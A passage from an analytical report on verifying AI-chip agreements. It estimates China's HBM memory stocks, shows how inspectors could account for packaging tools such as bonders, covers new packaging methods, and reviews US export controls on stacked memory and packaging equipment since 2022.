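| Used in 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, four stacks each | − 1.5 |
| Used in 610,000 Ascend 910Cs, eight stacks each | − 6.1 |
| **Left at the start of 2026** | **2.8** |

The remaining stacks would make 280,000 more 910Cs. This is a better model for a verifier because it subtracts from the stockpile both the stacks lost in failed packages and those Huawei has already used.

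Estimates of new Chinese memory differ even more. In September 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues expected CXMT, China's leading memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM will go into about 240,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs that year. With four stacks each and a package yield of 80 percent, making them would take 1.2 million stacks. Other Chinese companies will get some of CXMT's output, but the total would still be far below 7 million.

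The gap between the two estimates looks smaller in accelerators than in stacks. AI Frontiers' estimate of 600,000 accelerators is two and a half times Epoch AI's 240,000, but is based on nearly six times as many stacks. The gap narrows because Epoch AI assumes half as many stacks per accelerator and fewer failures.

A count of China's bonders probably couldn't have shown which estimate was right. Seven million working stacks of eight dies would take about 61 million bonds, allowing for failed stacks. Ten bonders could make that many at 1,000 bonds an hour each, or twenty at 500. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues argue that Chinese firms could run older bonders at lower speeds without adding much to the cost. Finding 30 bonders in China would have been consistent with every estimate.

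### Keeping account of the tools

The formula needs the number of bonders in place, which inspectors would have to update every year:

closing inventory = opening inventory + deliveries + transfers in − transfers out − retirements

Suppose a country declares 200 bonders on 1 January. During the year it buys 60 new machines, receives 5 used ones from abroad, exports 10 and scraps 15. It should have 240 on 31 December, and inspectors who found only 236 would ask where the other four had gone. In an estimate of that year's output, the 60 new machines should count as about 30 machines running all year if they arrived at a steady rate.

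The opening inventory is the most important entry because an undeclared bonder can keep working for years without causing a discrepancy in later accounts. A substrate plant, by contrast, eventually uses up any undeclared film. If the country had 212 bonders at the start and declared 200, the records of its later purchases and sales could still all match. In the central case, the 12 undeclared bonders could stack memory for about 614,000 accelerators a year.

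The first declaration should also cover TC bonders used for other work. Patel reported in 2022 that Intel owned nearly 300, mostly for packaging its own processors, and that a new plant in Malaysia would double the number. That is more than the world's reported purchases of HBM bonders in 2024. Intel's machines were custom designs and might not suit thin memory dies, but if the declaration left out all such bonders, an owner could convert some to HBM production without any change in the account.

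Deliveries are easier to check because the toolmaker and the buyer can each report the same serial number. Customs records can provide a third source for exports, which made up nearly 90 percent of Hanmi's sales in early 2025, according to a Korean report cited by TrendForce.

Transfers and retirements create more opportunities for cheating. An owner could report a bonder as scrapped and move it to another building, or strip two broken machines to repair a third. Inspectors would need to watch the destruction of retired machines, or at least remove their bonding heads. They should also record upgrades, which raise output without changing the number of bonders.

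### How many hidden bonders would matter

A hidden operation would probably be slower and less reliable than a commercial plant. Suppose each of its bonders makes 500 bonds an hour, and its stack yield and package yield are both 70 percent. An accelerator like the H100, with six stacks of eight dies, needs 48 successful bonds. With these losses, the operation would use about 98 bonds for each working accelerator, which would take one bonder about 12 minutes.

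Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in several proposed agreements. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require monitoring of groups of accelerators with more computing power than 16 H100s. Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (both 2025) set limits in operations per second, with one level that requires a licence and a higher one that nobody may exceed. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which gives the following comparison:

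| Limit | In H100s | Bonding time needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, monitoring | 16 | 3 hours |
| Miotti and colleagues, licence | 100 | 20 hours |
| Aguirre, licence | 1,000 | 196 hours |
| Miotti and colleagues, ban | 10,000 | 1,960 hours |
| Aguirre, ban | 100,000 | 19,600 hours |

Counting tools can't enforce the lowest limits. A declared bonder could stack enough memory for 16 accelerators in one afternoon, so a cheater wouldn't need to hide a machine. A count is more useful at the highest limit, because 19,600 hours of bonding would take about three bonders a year. Inspectors would still need to account for several hundred machines to within about 1 percent.

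How much three missing bonders matter depends on how many accelerators are already unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect much of the rest to be traceable too, leaving perhaps a million untraced. In a year, three hidden bonders could add about a tenth of that number, and 32 could match it. A few missing machines would be tolerable at the start of an agreement, when the uncertainty about existing chips is much greater than the machines' yearly output, but they would become more serious with each year they kept working.

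The hidden operation would also need about 9.8 million memory dies to make 100,000 accelerators. At 300 usable dies per wafer, that is about 33,000 wafers, or about 1 percent of what Patel, Kourabi and colleagues expected CXMT to process in 2026. A large memory plant might be able to divert that many and report them as defective. But the plant would be very hard to hide, so inspectors would have a better chance of detecting the diversion there than of finding three bonders in an unmarked building.

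A state could also avoid HBM altogether. Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators in 2026 will be Ascend 950PRs, which probably use slower memory mounted farther from the processor. If they do, even a perfect count of HBM bonders would miss all 750,000 of them.

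## Packaging methods that use other equipment

A list of tracked tools has to reflect the packaging methods in use at the time, and those methods are changing. Wang (2026) reports in *Intel takes aim at TSMC's CoWoS lead with EMIB-T* that Intel, Marvell and TSMC all presented new methods at a 2026 engineering conference because packages are reaching their limits. Most of the alternatives now on sale or in development would remove only one or two items from a tracking list, but bonding memory directly onto the processor would remove several, including the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

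### Bridges buried in the substrate

Intel's embedded multi-die interconnect bridge (EMIB) uses small pieces of silicon instead of an interposer. The plant sets each bridge into a hollow in the substrate, covers it with insulating film and makes contacts through the film to the bridge. The bridges sit under the edges of neighbouring dies, according to GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026). The newest version, EMIB-T, adds through-silicon vias (TSVs) that bring power up through the bridge. A package 80 millimetres square uses 12 bridges and one 120 millimetres square uses 20, according to Kwon's *인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산* (2026).

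An accelerator made this way uses no interposer wafers, so an estimate based on CoWoS wafers would not count it. Making it still requires HBM, a substrate and a bonder, such as Hanmi's, to attach the dies. A monitoring list would also need to cover the machines that place the bridges and Intel's packaging plants. Intel plans to spend about $2.7 billion over two years on equipment and automation at its site in Penang, Malaysia.

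EMIB-T doesn't appear to sacrifice bandwidth. *Intel EMIB-T Breaks Past Existing AI & HPC Scaling Limits* (Mujtaba, 2026) describes designs in which each HBM4E data line carries more than 12 billion bits a second, compared with about 9.4 billion in NVIDIA's Rubin.

Larger packages are harder to make. A circuit-board panel of 510 by 515 millimetres has room for 36 substrates 80 millimetres square, but only 16 substrates 120 millimetres square. Li (2026), in *英特尔称已完成三大HBM厂商认证，9倍光罩封装启动生产*, reports that Intel's engineers named warping, shrinkage of the insulating layers and the reliability of the solder joints as the main difficulties. Intel says its yield is above its year-end target but has given no figure for the largest package. Hess (2026), in *Intel offers bonuses to speed up Ohio fab construction*, reported a yield of 90 percent for EMIB-T in August. At that yield, a plant would waste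 five times as many HBM stacks as at the 98 percent TSMC reports for its 5.5-field packages.

Intel has shipped more than 150 million units using older EMIB and Foveros, its method for stacking dies. EMIB-T is only in initial production, and Intel plans to increase output in 2027. *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Microsoft became the first company to commit publicly to EMIB in November. The announcement did not specify which chip would use it.

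Inspectors would also have to check how each manufacturer measures package size. Intel describes its 120-millimetre package as nine reticles (exposure fields) in size. But GeekRadar points out that Intel counts the area of the compute and memory dies, while TSMC counts the area of the interposer. Two packages with the same declared size could therefore hold quite different amounts of silicon.

### Organic fan-out and large panels

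In fan-out packaging, a plant moulds resin around the dies and builds copper and polymer wiring across the surface, so the connections can extend beyond the dies' edges. An organic interposer made this way needs no silicon wafer or TSVs. The plant instead needs moulding presses and machines that coat the surface with polymer and print the wiring.

TSMC already uses this method in volume for CoWoS-R, with coarser wiring than on silicon. The American contractor Amkor had qualified its own fan-out interposers by early 2024 and was qualifying customers' products, according to Chip Scale Review's *Readying the supply chain for chiplets and heterogeneous integration* (2024). Some products combine fan-out with silicon bridges. TechInsights' *The Silicon Bridge and Heterogeneous Integration* (2023) compares two of them, AMD's MI210 accelerator and Apple's M1 Ultra, a desktop processor. A plant equipped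 for this work could therefore be making accelerators or desktop processors.

With large rectangular panels, inspectors would count panels instead of wafers. A panel of 510 by 515 millimetres could hold 49 interposers of 5.5 fields, while a 300-millimetre wafer holds nine. For interposers of 14 fields, a panel could hold 16 and a wafer two. An inspector who counted each panel as one wafer would underestimate output by a factor of five to eight.

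Wafer grinders and temporary bonders can't handle panels of this size, so a list restricted to 300-millimetre equipment would miss the machines that replace them. Some of those machines would come from companies with experience in displays or circuit boards. I-Connect007, for example, lists a panel coater from Toray Engineering. The main drawback is lower yield, because a large panel is harder to keep flat and coat evenly. TSMC is still developing the method for AI packages, and panels are not yet a major source of accelerators.

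### Glass cores

A glass core replaces the stiff sheet of glass cloth and resin in the middle of a substrate. It would make Nittobo's low-expansion cloth unnecessary, but the layers on either side would still need an insulating film such as ABF. The substrate maker would have to buy solid glass sheets and machines that make holes through them, usually with a laser followed by chemical etching. Glass stays flatter than cloth and resin, which should help with very large packages, but it can crack during drilling and cutting.

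Nothing suggests that glass cores are in volume production for accelerators. IDTechEx's *Advanced Semiconductor Packaging 2025-2035* forecasts wider use as the supply chain matures. For now, whoever maintains a monitoring list could simply ask substrate makers to declare any glass-core line they build.

### Memory bonded onto the processor

A plant can also join DRAM dies directly to a processor by hybrid bonding, instead of placing a separate HBM stack beside it. The connections are much shorter and closer together than with HBM. In *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) give a spacing of 3 micrometres, or 110,000 connections per square millimetre, and say that reading a bit takes about 80 percent less energy than reading one from HBM.

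The researchers, from Peking University, the memory company UniIC and other organisations, tested their simulator against a real chip. Its four DRAM dies sit on a 7-nanometre logic die. They also compared the design with NVIDIA's H200:

| | Test chip | NVIDIA H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 16 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| Arithmetic (16-bit) | 253 trillion operations/s | 989 trillion operations/s |
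| Power | 242 W at peak | 700 W |
| Process for the logic | 7 nm | 4 nm |

The test chip has more than three times the H200's bandwidth but only about a quarter of its arithmetic speed. That tradeoff is reasonable for generating text, where memory is usually the limit, but poor for training. The chip's 80 gigabytes of memory is also less than a third of Rubin's 288. Heat is another problem, because the memory sits directly on the processor and DRAM loses its charge faster when hot. The researchers' software lowers the simulated chip's clock speed when it gets too hot.

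Such a chip uses no HBM, so a count of thermocompression (TC) bonders would miss it. It also doesn't need an interposer to reach its memory. SMIC already makes 7-nanometre logic without EUV machines. A list of equipment to track would have to include wafer-to-wafer hybrid bonders. If one machine joined three pairs of wafers an hour for 70 percent of the year, it could complete about 4,600 five-wafer stacks, each containing roughly 60 chips of this size. If 90 percent of the dies on each wafer worked, the machine would supply about 160,000 working chips. That is around three times the central estimate for one TC bonder, though each chip would have much less memory.

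Production of these AI chips still appears limited. In *Hardware-Software Co-design for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Serving Accelerator*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) report that their industry partners consider four-layer stacking a mature process, but give no sales figures. According to LaPedus, in *AMD, Qualcomm Debut New Packaging Technologies*, the American chip designer Qualcomm plans to put stacked DRAM close to the accelerator logic in its AI250 system, and claims six times the bandwidth per watt of HBM.

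### The Jasminer X4 as evidence

The first commercial product known to use this method was the Jasminer X4, a Chinese chip for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. TechInsights' *China breaks through restrictions with advanced chiplet strategy* (2023) announced the discovery and asked whether the chip was a quiet response to trade restrictions.

Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch describe two ways to avoid American technology in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. One is "designing out" the technology by switching suppliers, and the other is "designing around" it by developing a method that doesn't need it. They call the Jasminer X4 perhaps the most alarming example of designing around. They also cite the flash memory maker YMTC, which used hybrid bonding in a 232-layer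 chip. They conclude that export controls may have encouraged Chinese engineers to invent methods instead of copying them.

Whitney and colleagues also caution that few Chinese designs combining several small dies had become products, and that large-scale production remained difficult. Two American toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, funded the study, and its argument against broad packaging controls serves their commercial interest, although this doesn't make the argument wrong.

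The mining chip is good evidence that someone in China could bond memory to a large logic die well enough to sell the result. The logic die measures 32 by 21 millimetres and uses an old 40-nanometre-class process from the Chinese foundry XMC, according to Or-Bach, who runs the American company MonolithIC 3D. TechInsights' *SunLune Jasminer X4 Near Memory Etherium Miner with Wafer-to-Wafer Hybrid Bonding* identifies the bonding method as wafer-to-wafer hybrid bonding.

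Ethereum mining hardware is much weaker evidence about AI accelerators. Mining depended on memory bandwidth, as text generation does, because it repeatedly read small pieces of a file of several gigabytes. But it needed far less memory and arithmetic than a large language model, and each chip could work almost independently, whereas AI accelerators have to exchange data constantly and run complicated software.

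The chip was also probably not a response to the main US controls. Ethereum abandoned mining in September 2022, a month before those controls, so SunLune almost certainly designed the chip before then. The company may have been reacting to earlier restrictions on Chinese companies, or trying to build a better mining machine.

Other evidence makes the link to AI more plausible. Or-Bach describes a 2022 Alibaba chip for recommending products, which stacked 25-nanometre DRAM on 55-nanometre logic and had a bandwidth of 1.38 terabytes a second. He also quotes the Chinese company Seehi as saying that it proved its stacking methods in mining chips before using them in an AI design. Together with the 2026 test chip, these examples strengthen the case for recording wafer-to-wafer bonders. They don't show that Chinese companies can make such accelerators in large numbers. Qualcomm's plans also suggest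 that companies have good technical reasons to use the method even without export controls.

### Which tracked items would remain

The table shows which items on a list based on today's accelerators each method would still use.

| Method | TC bonders for HBM | Silicon interposer | Low-expansion glass cloth | ABF film | Volume production in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMIB-T | Yes | No; small bridges | Yes | Yes | Not yet; increase planned for 2027 |
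| Organic fan-out | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large panels | Yes | Depends on design | Yes | Yes | Not for leading accelerators |
| Glass core | Yes | Depends on design | No | Yes | No |
| Memory on logic | No | No | Depends on size | Probably | Mining chip sold; AI use limited |

Finished substrates are the item most likely to remain useful to track as packaging methods change, because all these packages still need a base that connects them to a circuit board. Inspectors could not determine what is inside a package from substrate records alone, so they would also have to open samples.

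### Naming tools or defining their performance

Negotiators could add tools to the list whenever a new packaging method appears. This produces few false alarms, because each entry can name a particular kind of machine. The main drawback is delay. The United States introduced broad chip controls in October 2022 but did not extend them to more equipment for HBM and advanced packaging until December 2024, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. By then, Intel had been using advanced packaging for at least five years, based on the dates in Shilov's *Analyzing Intel's EMIB and Foveros advanced packaging roadmaps* (2026).

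If customers kept ordering Besi hybrid bonders at the 2026 rate of about seven a month, a 26-month delay would let them order about 180 before anyone had to report them. A treaty could require toolmakers to declare those past sales, but knowledge that had already spread would be harder to recover. Wilcox (2026), in *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach*, describes a permanent licence that AMD gave the Chinese packaging company Tongfu in 2016, nine years before the packaging controls he discusses. Agreement among many states could take even longer than 26 months. CSIS (2025) judged the existing multilateral export control system too inflexible and slow for targeted restrictions.

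The alternative is to define equipment by what it can do, such as how accurately it places a die or how closely spaced the connections can be. A new model from an unknown supplier would then be covered from its first sale. But the choice of threshold matters a great deal. Solder microbumps in advanced packages are typically 40 to 50 micrometres apart, and hybrid bonding goes below 10, according to IDTechEx. SemiAnalysis' *Advanced Packaging Part 2* describes ordinary flip-chip bonding as extremely common but versions below 100 micrometres as much less so. These figures suggest three possible limits:

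| Connection spacing | What the rule would cover | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Below 100 µm | Nearly all bonders for HBM and AI packages | Many tools for ordinary processors |
| Below 60 µm | Most of the same bonders | Still includes tools for some PC processors |
| Below 10 µm | Hybrid bonders | Misses solder-based HBM; includes tools for camera sensors |

Even the middle limit would produce many false alarms. Market figures for 2025 suggest that around 40 percent of spending on TC bonders was for uses other than HBM. Placement accuracy has a similar problem, because companies also need very accurate machines to assemble optical components.

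Companies also have an incentive to design products that fall just outside a performance limit. According to CSIS, after the 2022 controls NVIDIA sold China slightly slower chips that US officials considered nearly as useful for training AI. The government took a year to tighten the rule. A toolmaker could likewise advertise a bonder as slightly less accurate than it is, so inspectors would need to test machines instead of relying on brochures. A rule based on bonding precision would also leave out coaters, moulding presses and ovens.

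False alarms are much less of a problem in a register than in a licensing system. Whitney and colleagues warn that controls on widely available packaging technology would overwhelm the US office that handles export licences, since officials would have to judge each sale. A register would only require the seller to report the machine and its buyer. Negotiators could therefore set a broad performance limit for reporting, perhaps at 60 micrometres, and use a shorter list of named tools to decide which plants to inspect.

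An annual review should keep up with methods that develop as publicly as EMIB-T. Intel supplied customers with more than 20 test chips in 2026, a year before its planned increase in production, and has announced larger packages for 2028. Reviewers could add the necessary equipment while customers were still testing their designs.

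## Export controls on stacked memory and packaging tools since 2022

The United States has restricted China's access to AI chips and advanced chipmaking tools since October 2022, but it had no specific control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) until December 2024. These rules are useful for designing a verification system because they contain tested legal definitions of the memory and some of the tools that inspectors would look for, and because every licence application leaves a record of a proposed sale.

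### Four rounds of rules

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of fast processors and the tools for making advanced chips. It also required American suppliers to get permission to serve Chinese plants that made such chips, including the most advanced DRAM. In October 2023 it added more tools and tightened the limits on processors. The bureau also told foundries to treat an order for a chip with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more than 50 billion transistors as a warning sign.

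The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) was the first rule to deal directly with stacked memory. Six weeks later, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave new duties to foundries and packaging companies.

| Rule | Stacked memory | Tools | Advanced DRAM means |
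|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | No separate control | Tools for advanced chips | Half-pitch of 18 nm or less |
| October 2023 | A warning sign for foundries | More tools for advanced chips | Unchanged |
| December 2024 | Licence for every stack then in production | Via etchers added | Cell under 0.0019 µm², or over 0.288 gigabits per mm² |
| January 2025 | Part of the test for AI processors | More lithography items | Cell under 0.0026 µm², over 0.20 gigabits per mm², or over 3,000 vias per die |

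### The threshold for memory

The December 2024 rule defines controlled HBM by its memory bandwidth density, which is a stack's bandwidth divided by its area. Exporters need a licence to send a stack to China if its density is more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. An HBM4 stack that delivers 2,000 gigabytes a second and covers 141 square millimetres has a density of about 14, seven times the limit. The bureau chose density over total bandwidth so that designers couldn't avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks. Officials normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned buyers and approve them for foreign-owned ones.

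An exception for slower stacks, those below 3.3, includes a check similar to one a treaty inspector would make. A company from the United States or a close partner country may send these stacks to a packaging plant in China without a licence if the finished chips stay below the limits for AI processors. If the plant is Chinese-owned, it must return the finished chips to the exporter, who counts the stacks inside and compares the total with the number sent. If the gap is more than 1 percent, the exporter must stop further shipments until it has explained the gap. If it can't, it has 60 days to report the gap to the bureau.

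This is a material balance like the one for ABF film, but easier, because stacks come in whole numbers. But a plant that received a million stacks could lose 10,000 without exceeding the tolerance, enough for 1,250 accelerators with eight stacks each. The bureau expected only ten discrepancy reports a year.

### The tools on the list

US rules give each kind of controlled equipment a code. The strictest of the codes relevant here is 3B001, which includes two kinds of etcher for through-silicon vias (TSVs). One exposes the buried ends of the vias after grinding. The other makes the holes, and exporters need a licence to send it anywhere in China if it meets three conditions:

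1. It etches silicon faster than 7 micrometres a minute.
2. The depth of the holes varies by no more than 2 percent across the wafer.
3. It can make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide.

A typical HBM via, 5 micrometres wide and 50 deep, only just meets the third condition. The first condition, on etching speed, is easier to avoid. A toolmaker could design an etcher limited to 6 micrometres a minute, and a plant could make up for the lower speed by buying seven machines instead of six. The deposition tools that line and fill the vias have no TSV-specific entry in 3B001.

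A second code, 3B993, covers tools that help make advanced chips but also have legitimate uses in making older ones. Exporters need licences for these tools only when the buyer is a plant of particular concern. The list includes etching, deposition, lithography, heating, cleaning and measurement tools, but no bonders or grinders.

Bonders appear only under 3B991, an older and much weaker control that doesn't require a licence for most sales to China. It covers die bonders that are designed for "hybrid integrated circuits" and place parts to within 10 micrometres. "Hybrid integrated circuit" is an old term for a circuit assembled from separate components on a shared base, and is unrelated to hybrid bonding. 3B991 also covers equipment for processing the backs of wafers thinner than 100 micrometres and then separating them, which could describe some of the tools used on HBM wafers.

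AI Frontiers criticises the December 2024 controls for leaving out hybrid bonding equipment. The controls do omit it, and no entry names thermocompression (TC) bonders either. The tools most useful for estimating HBM output are therefore among the least controlled.

The rules do make it harder for Chinese companies to build their own bonders. Exporters need a licence to send China any item on the US control list if it will help a Chinese company develop or make tools under these codes, including 3B991. In December 2024 the bureau removed wording that distinguished tools for chip plants from tools for packaging.

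### Tools made outside the United States

Most packaging tools come from other countries, so the bureau relies on foreign direct product rules. These extend US export controls to foreign goods made with, or containing the products of, US technology. The December 2024 rule added two:

- One applies to the most sensitive tools, including via etchers, when they are going anywhere in China.
- The other applies to a longer list of tools, but only when they are going to plants of particular concern.

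Both rules apply to a foreign tool if it contains even one chip made with American equipment. The bureau presumes that every chip was made with such equipment, so almost any modern machine meets this condition. The second rule originally applied to 16 organisations on the Entity List. In January 2025 the bureau extended it to any Chinese plant that makes advanced processors or advanced DRAM, whether or not its owner is on the list. The extension matters for CXMT, China's leading memory maker, which AI Frontiers reported was still not on the list in February 2026.

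The rules exempt exports from 33 countries whose governments can impose their own controls on the tools. Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and Austria are among them, but South Korea and Singapore are not. The following table shows how the rules apply to the main suppliers of packaging tools, leaving out each country's own controls.

| Exported from | Examples | US licence for via etchers to China | US licence for bonders to a plant of concern |
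|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, Germany, Austria | Besi, SUSS, EV Group | No | No |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron, DISCO | No | No |
| South Korea | Hanmi, SEMES, Hanwha | Yes, unless Korean controls are equivalent | No |
| Singapore | ASMPT | Yes, unless Singapore's controls are equivalent | Only if the machine fits the old bonder entry |

The last column does not apply to South Korea, a close partner outside the group of 33, because the rule for plants of concern requires licences for exports from such countries only when the tools fall under 3B993. Hanmi can therefore probably sell TC bonders to Chinese memory makers without American permission, and US licence files would contain no record of the sale.

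### What counts as advanced DRAM

The definition of advanced DRAM determines which Chinese memory plants need licences for their supplies. The 2022 definition used half-pitch, which is half the distance between neighbouring lines in a repeating pattern. The bureau found that a plant could fit in more memory without reducing the half-pitch, by redesigning its cells or stacking its dies. It therefore switched to memory cell area and memory per square millimetre.

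Stacking now counts toward the limit because the second measure divides a stack's total memory by the area it covers. A 36-gigabyte HBM4 stack holds 288 gigabits in 141 square millimetres, or about 2 gigabits per square millimetre, ten times the January 2025 limit. A stack of eight older dies could exceed the limit even if each die alone fell well below it.

The January 2025 rule added a test based on through-silicon vias, classifying any DRAM die with more than 3,000 of them as advanced. An HBM4 die has roughly 20,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained only that it wanted to cover all the memory it had originally meant to control. The test is probably also useful because officials can apply it before the dies are stacked. If one company makes the wafers and another stacks the dies, as in Huawei's HBM project, the wafer plant never holds a finished stack whose density officials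 could calculate.

A treaty could use this test. Inspectors with a microscope and a sample die could count the vias in a small area and estimate the total, without learning how the memory maker designs its cells. They would still need to check what the dies were for, because a die with many vias could also go into other kinds of stacked memory.

### New duties for foundries and packaging companies

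The January 2025 rule addressed a way for customers to deceive foundries. A customer could order dies with slightly fewer than 50 billion transistors each to avoid scrutiny, then pay a packaging company to combine several into a powerful accelerator that the foundry might never see.

The bureau now presumes that any processor die made with a 16-nanometre or more advanced process is for a restricted AI chip. A foundry or packaging company that wants to export one can overcome the presumption in three ways:

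1. The chip's designer is on an approved list, or meets the conditions for temporary authorisation.
2. The foundry packages the die itself, outside China, and confirms that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. A packaging company on a second approved list does the work and confirms the same thing.

For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The packaging company therefore has to know the package's transistor count and may also need to confirm whether it contains HBM. The first lists had 33 designers, including NVIDIA, AMD and Alphabet, and 24 packaging companies, including TSMC, ASE and Amkor.

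Foundries must also report to the bureau every quarter on AI chips they make for designers with temporary authorisation. Each report gives the designer's name, the product and the number sold, and includes a completed questionnaire about the customer. A verifier would want such production figures, but the reports do not cover approved designers, which sell most of the world's accelerators.

It is also unclear how thoroughly the government enforces these duties. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a member of the House of Representatives has urged officials to enforce the requirement that chipmakers check their customers.

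### How memory kept reaching China

The December 2024 rule took effect on 2 December, but sellers of HBM had until 31 December to comply. AI Frontiers reports that Huawei and other Chinese companies bought 7 million stacks from Samsung in that month, probably worth more than $1 billion. They had already bought 6 million during nine months in which Washington signalled that controls were coming. Shipments already on their way on 6 January could still be delivered until 3 February.

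Seven million stacks is a surprisingly high figure for one month. If manufacturers worldwide made about 780 million HBM dies in 2025, as sales suggest, they produced 5 to 8 million stacks a month, depending on the number of dies per stack. Samsung would have needed a large inventory to deliver 7 million on its own, so the figure may include orders that it filled earlier or later. Even half as many would have been significant, since 3.5 million stacks are enough for 350,000 accelerators, assuming eight stacks per accelerator and a package yield of 80 percent.

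This episode shows that the date of a verifier's first inventory matters as much as the accuracy of later counts. If governments announced an agreement months before inspectors arrived, companies would have time to buy memory and hide it. Publishing the agreement and freezing sales on the same day would help, though negotiations between rivals are hard to keep secret for long.

Some memory also reached China inside other products. The HBM control doesn't apply to packages that combine memory with a processor if the package's main function is processing, because separate limits cover processors. According to AI Frontiers, several Taiwanese companies reportedly used this exclusion in late 2024 and early 2025. They attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors, so buyers could easily remove the memory in China. The companies' revenues later returned to normal, and SemiAnalysis concluded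 from this that the trade had stopped.

AI Frontiers recommends that officials warn chipmakers and packaging companies to watch for packages designed to be taken apart. Verifiers should therefore count HBM stacks wherever they are, including inside chips too weak to be classed as accelerators.

### The MATCH Act

The US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), in the version drafted for introduction in March, would require much broader controls and press other countries to adopt them. It would cover equipment in three ways:

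- It names some tools outright, including immersion lithography machines and tools for etching and filling TSVs, whatever their performance.
- It presumes that everything under 3B001, 3B002 (test and inspection equipment) and 3B993 is covered, unless officials decide otherwise.
- It tells officials to add any other tool that China and the other countries of concern don't make in large numbers at a quality comparable to the market leader's.

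The first provision would close the loophole for slow via etchers and cover the deposition tools that the current list omits. It would also cover etchers used to make camera sensors and other products with vias. Hybrid bonders aren't named, but officials could add them under the third provision if they judged that Chinese machines weren't yet comparable to Besi's.

Officials would have 60 days to list the tools and the Chinese plants concerned. They would also have to start talks at once with other supplier countries on adopting matching controls, including a ban on servicing tools at those plants. If a country hadn't adopted them after 150 days, or 240 with a waiver, the United States would apply its own controls to that country's exports. The exemption that now protects Dutch and Japanese toolmakers would in effect become conditional. Existing foreign-owned plants in China would remain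 exempt from the countrywide controls, and the act would expire after five years.

Supporters of the MATCH Act have tried to pass it as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress reliably approves. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July on a move to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the defence bill. The MATCH Act appears to be one of them. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

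Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). In *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Faisal (2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed and says the text of the defence bill could appear within days. Congress had not yet passed the measures, and negotiators may have changed which tools they cover.

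### Dutch, Japanese and Korean controls

Allied governments differ in their legal powers as well as their commercial interests. According to AI Frontiers, Japan can't restrict individual foreign companies as broadly as the United States does. Japan can control exports of a type of tool, but such controls are poorly targeted for equipment such as DISCO's grinders, which nearly every chip plant uses. A control strict enough to stop an HBM maker would also affect sensor and power-chip plants.

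Japan has also resisted American restrictions on particular buyers. AI Frontiers attributes the decision to keep CXMT off the Entity List in 2024 to extensive Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which earned 45 percent of its revenue in China. Tokyo Electron sells temporary bonders and via etchers, both of which a memory maker needs to produce HBM.

The Dutch government controls ASML's most capable machines but still allows sales of older immersion models. Besi's hybrid bonders would be a natural next subject for negotiations with Washington. Export controls on them would cost Besi less now than after memory makers adopt hybrid bonding for mass production.

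South Korea's decisions matter most for TC bonders, because its companies dominate that market. Hanmi's reported orders from Chinese memory makers suggest that Korean controls hadn't stopped the trade in 2025. The Korean government could require its toolmakers to report each bonder they export, which would create useful records without banning any exports. It would have to weigh the value of those records against the risk of sending Chinese customers to other suppliers.

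### Licence records as evidence

Licence applications identify the buyer, and they cover small sales that stock-exchange filings miss. The best records come from another exception in the December 2024 rule, for listed plants that don't currently make advanced chips. Only one plant owner was eligible at first. Its suppliers must:

1. notify the bureau 45 days before shipping, giving the buyer's name and address, the item, its price and the shipping date
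2. report within 30 days of installing a tool
3. confirm every year that the plant isn't using the tool to make advanced chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security expected 306 notices, 306 installation reports and 102 annual confirmations a year. These records are very close to the register that a treaty would need, and the paperwork seems manageable at this volume. But the exception excludes tools under 3B001 and 3B993, so the US government collects its most detailed records on the less sensitive machines. The supplier also provides the annual confirmation, and it may have little chance to see what the plant is producing.

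The December 2024 rule also covers neighbouring plants, such as the two SMIC plants connected by an overhead track. If wafers can move between buildings, exporters must treat both as advanced unless they can show otherwise. This rule makes sense for inspectors too, because it is much easier to see a bridge between two buildings than to follow the wafers that cross it.

Licence records have large gaps as evidence of production. They cover only sales that need a licence, which excludes most bonders, and they omit smuggled and Chinese-made tools. A licence for ten machines doesn't prove that ten arrived. A buyer also doesn't need a new licence to move a tool from a warehouse to the plant it was always meant for, so the address on file can be out of date. Officials have limited means to check. AI Frontiers supports a request to raise the bureau's budget by 60 percent to $303 million, which implies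 that it had about $190 million to enforce controls on every kind of export.

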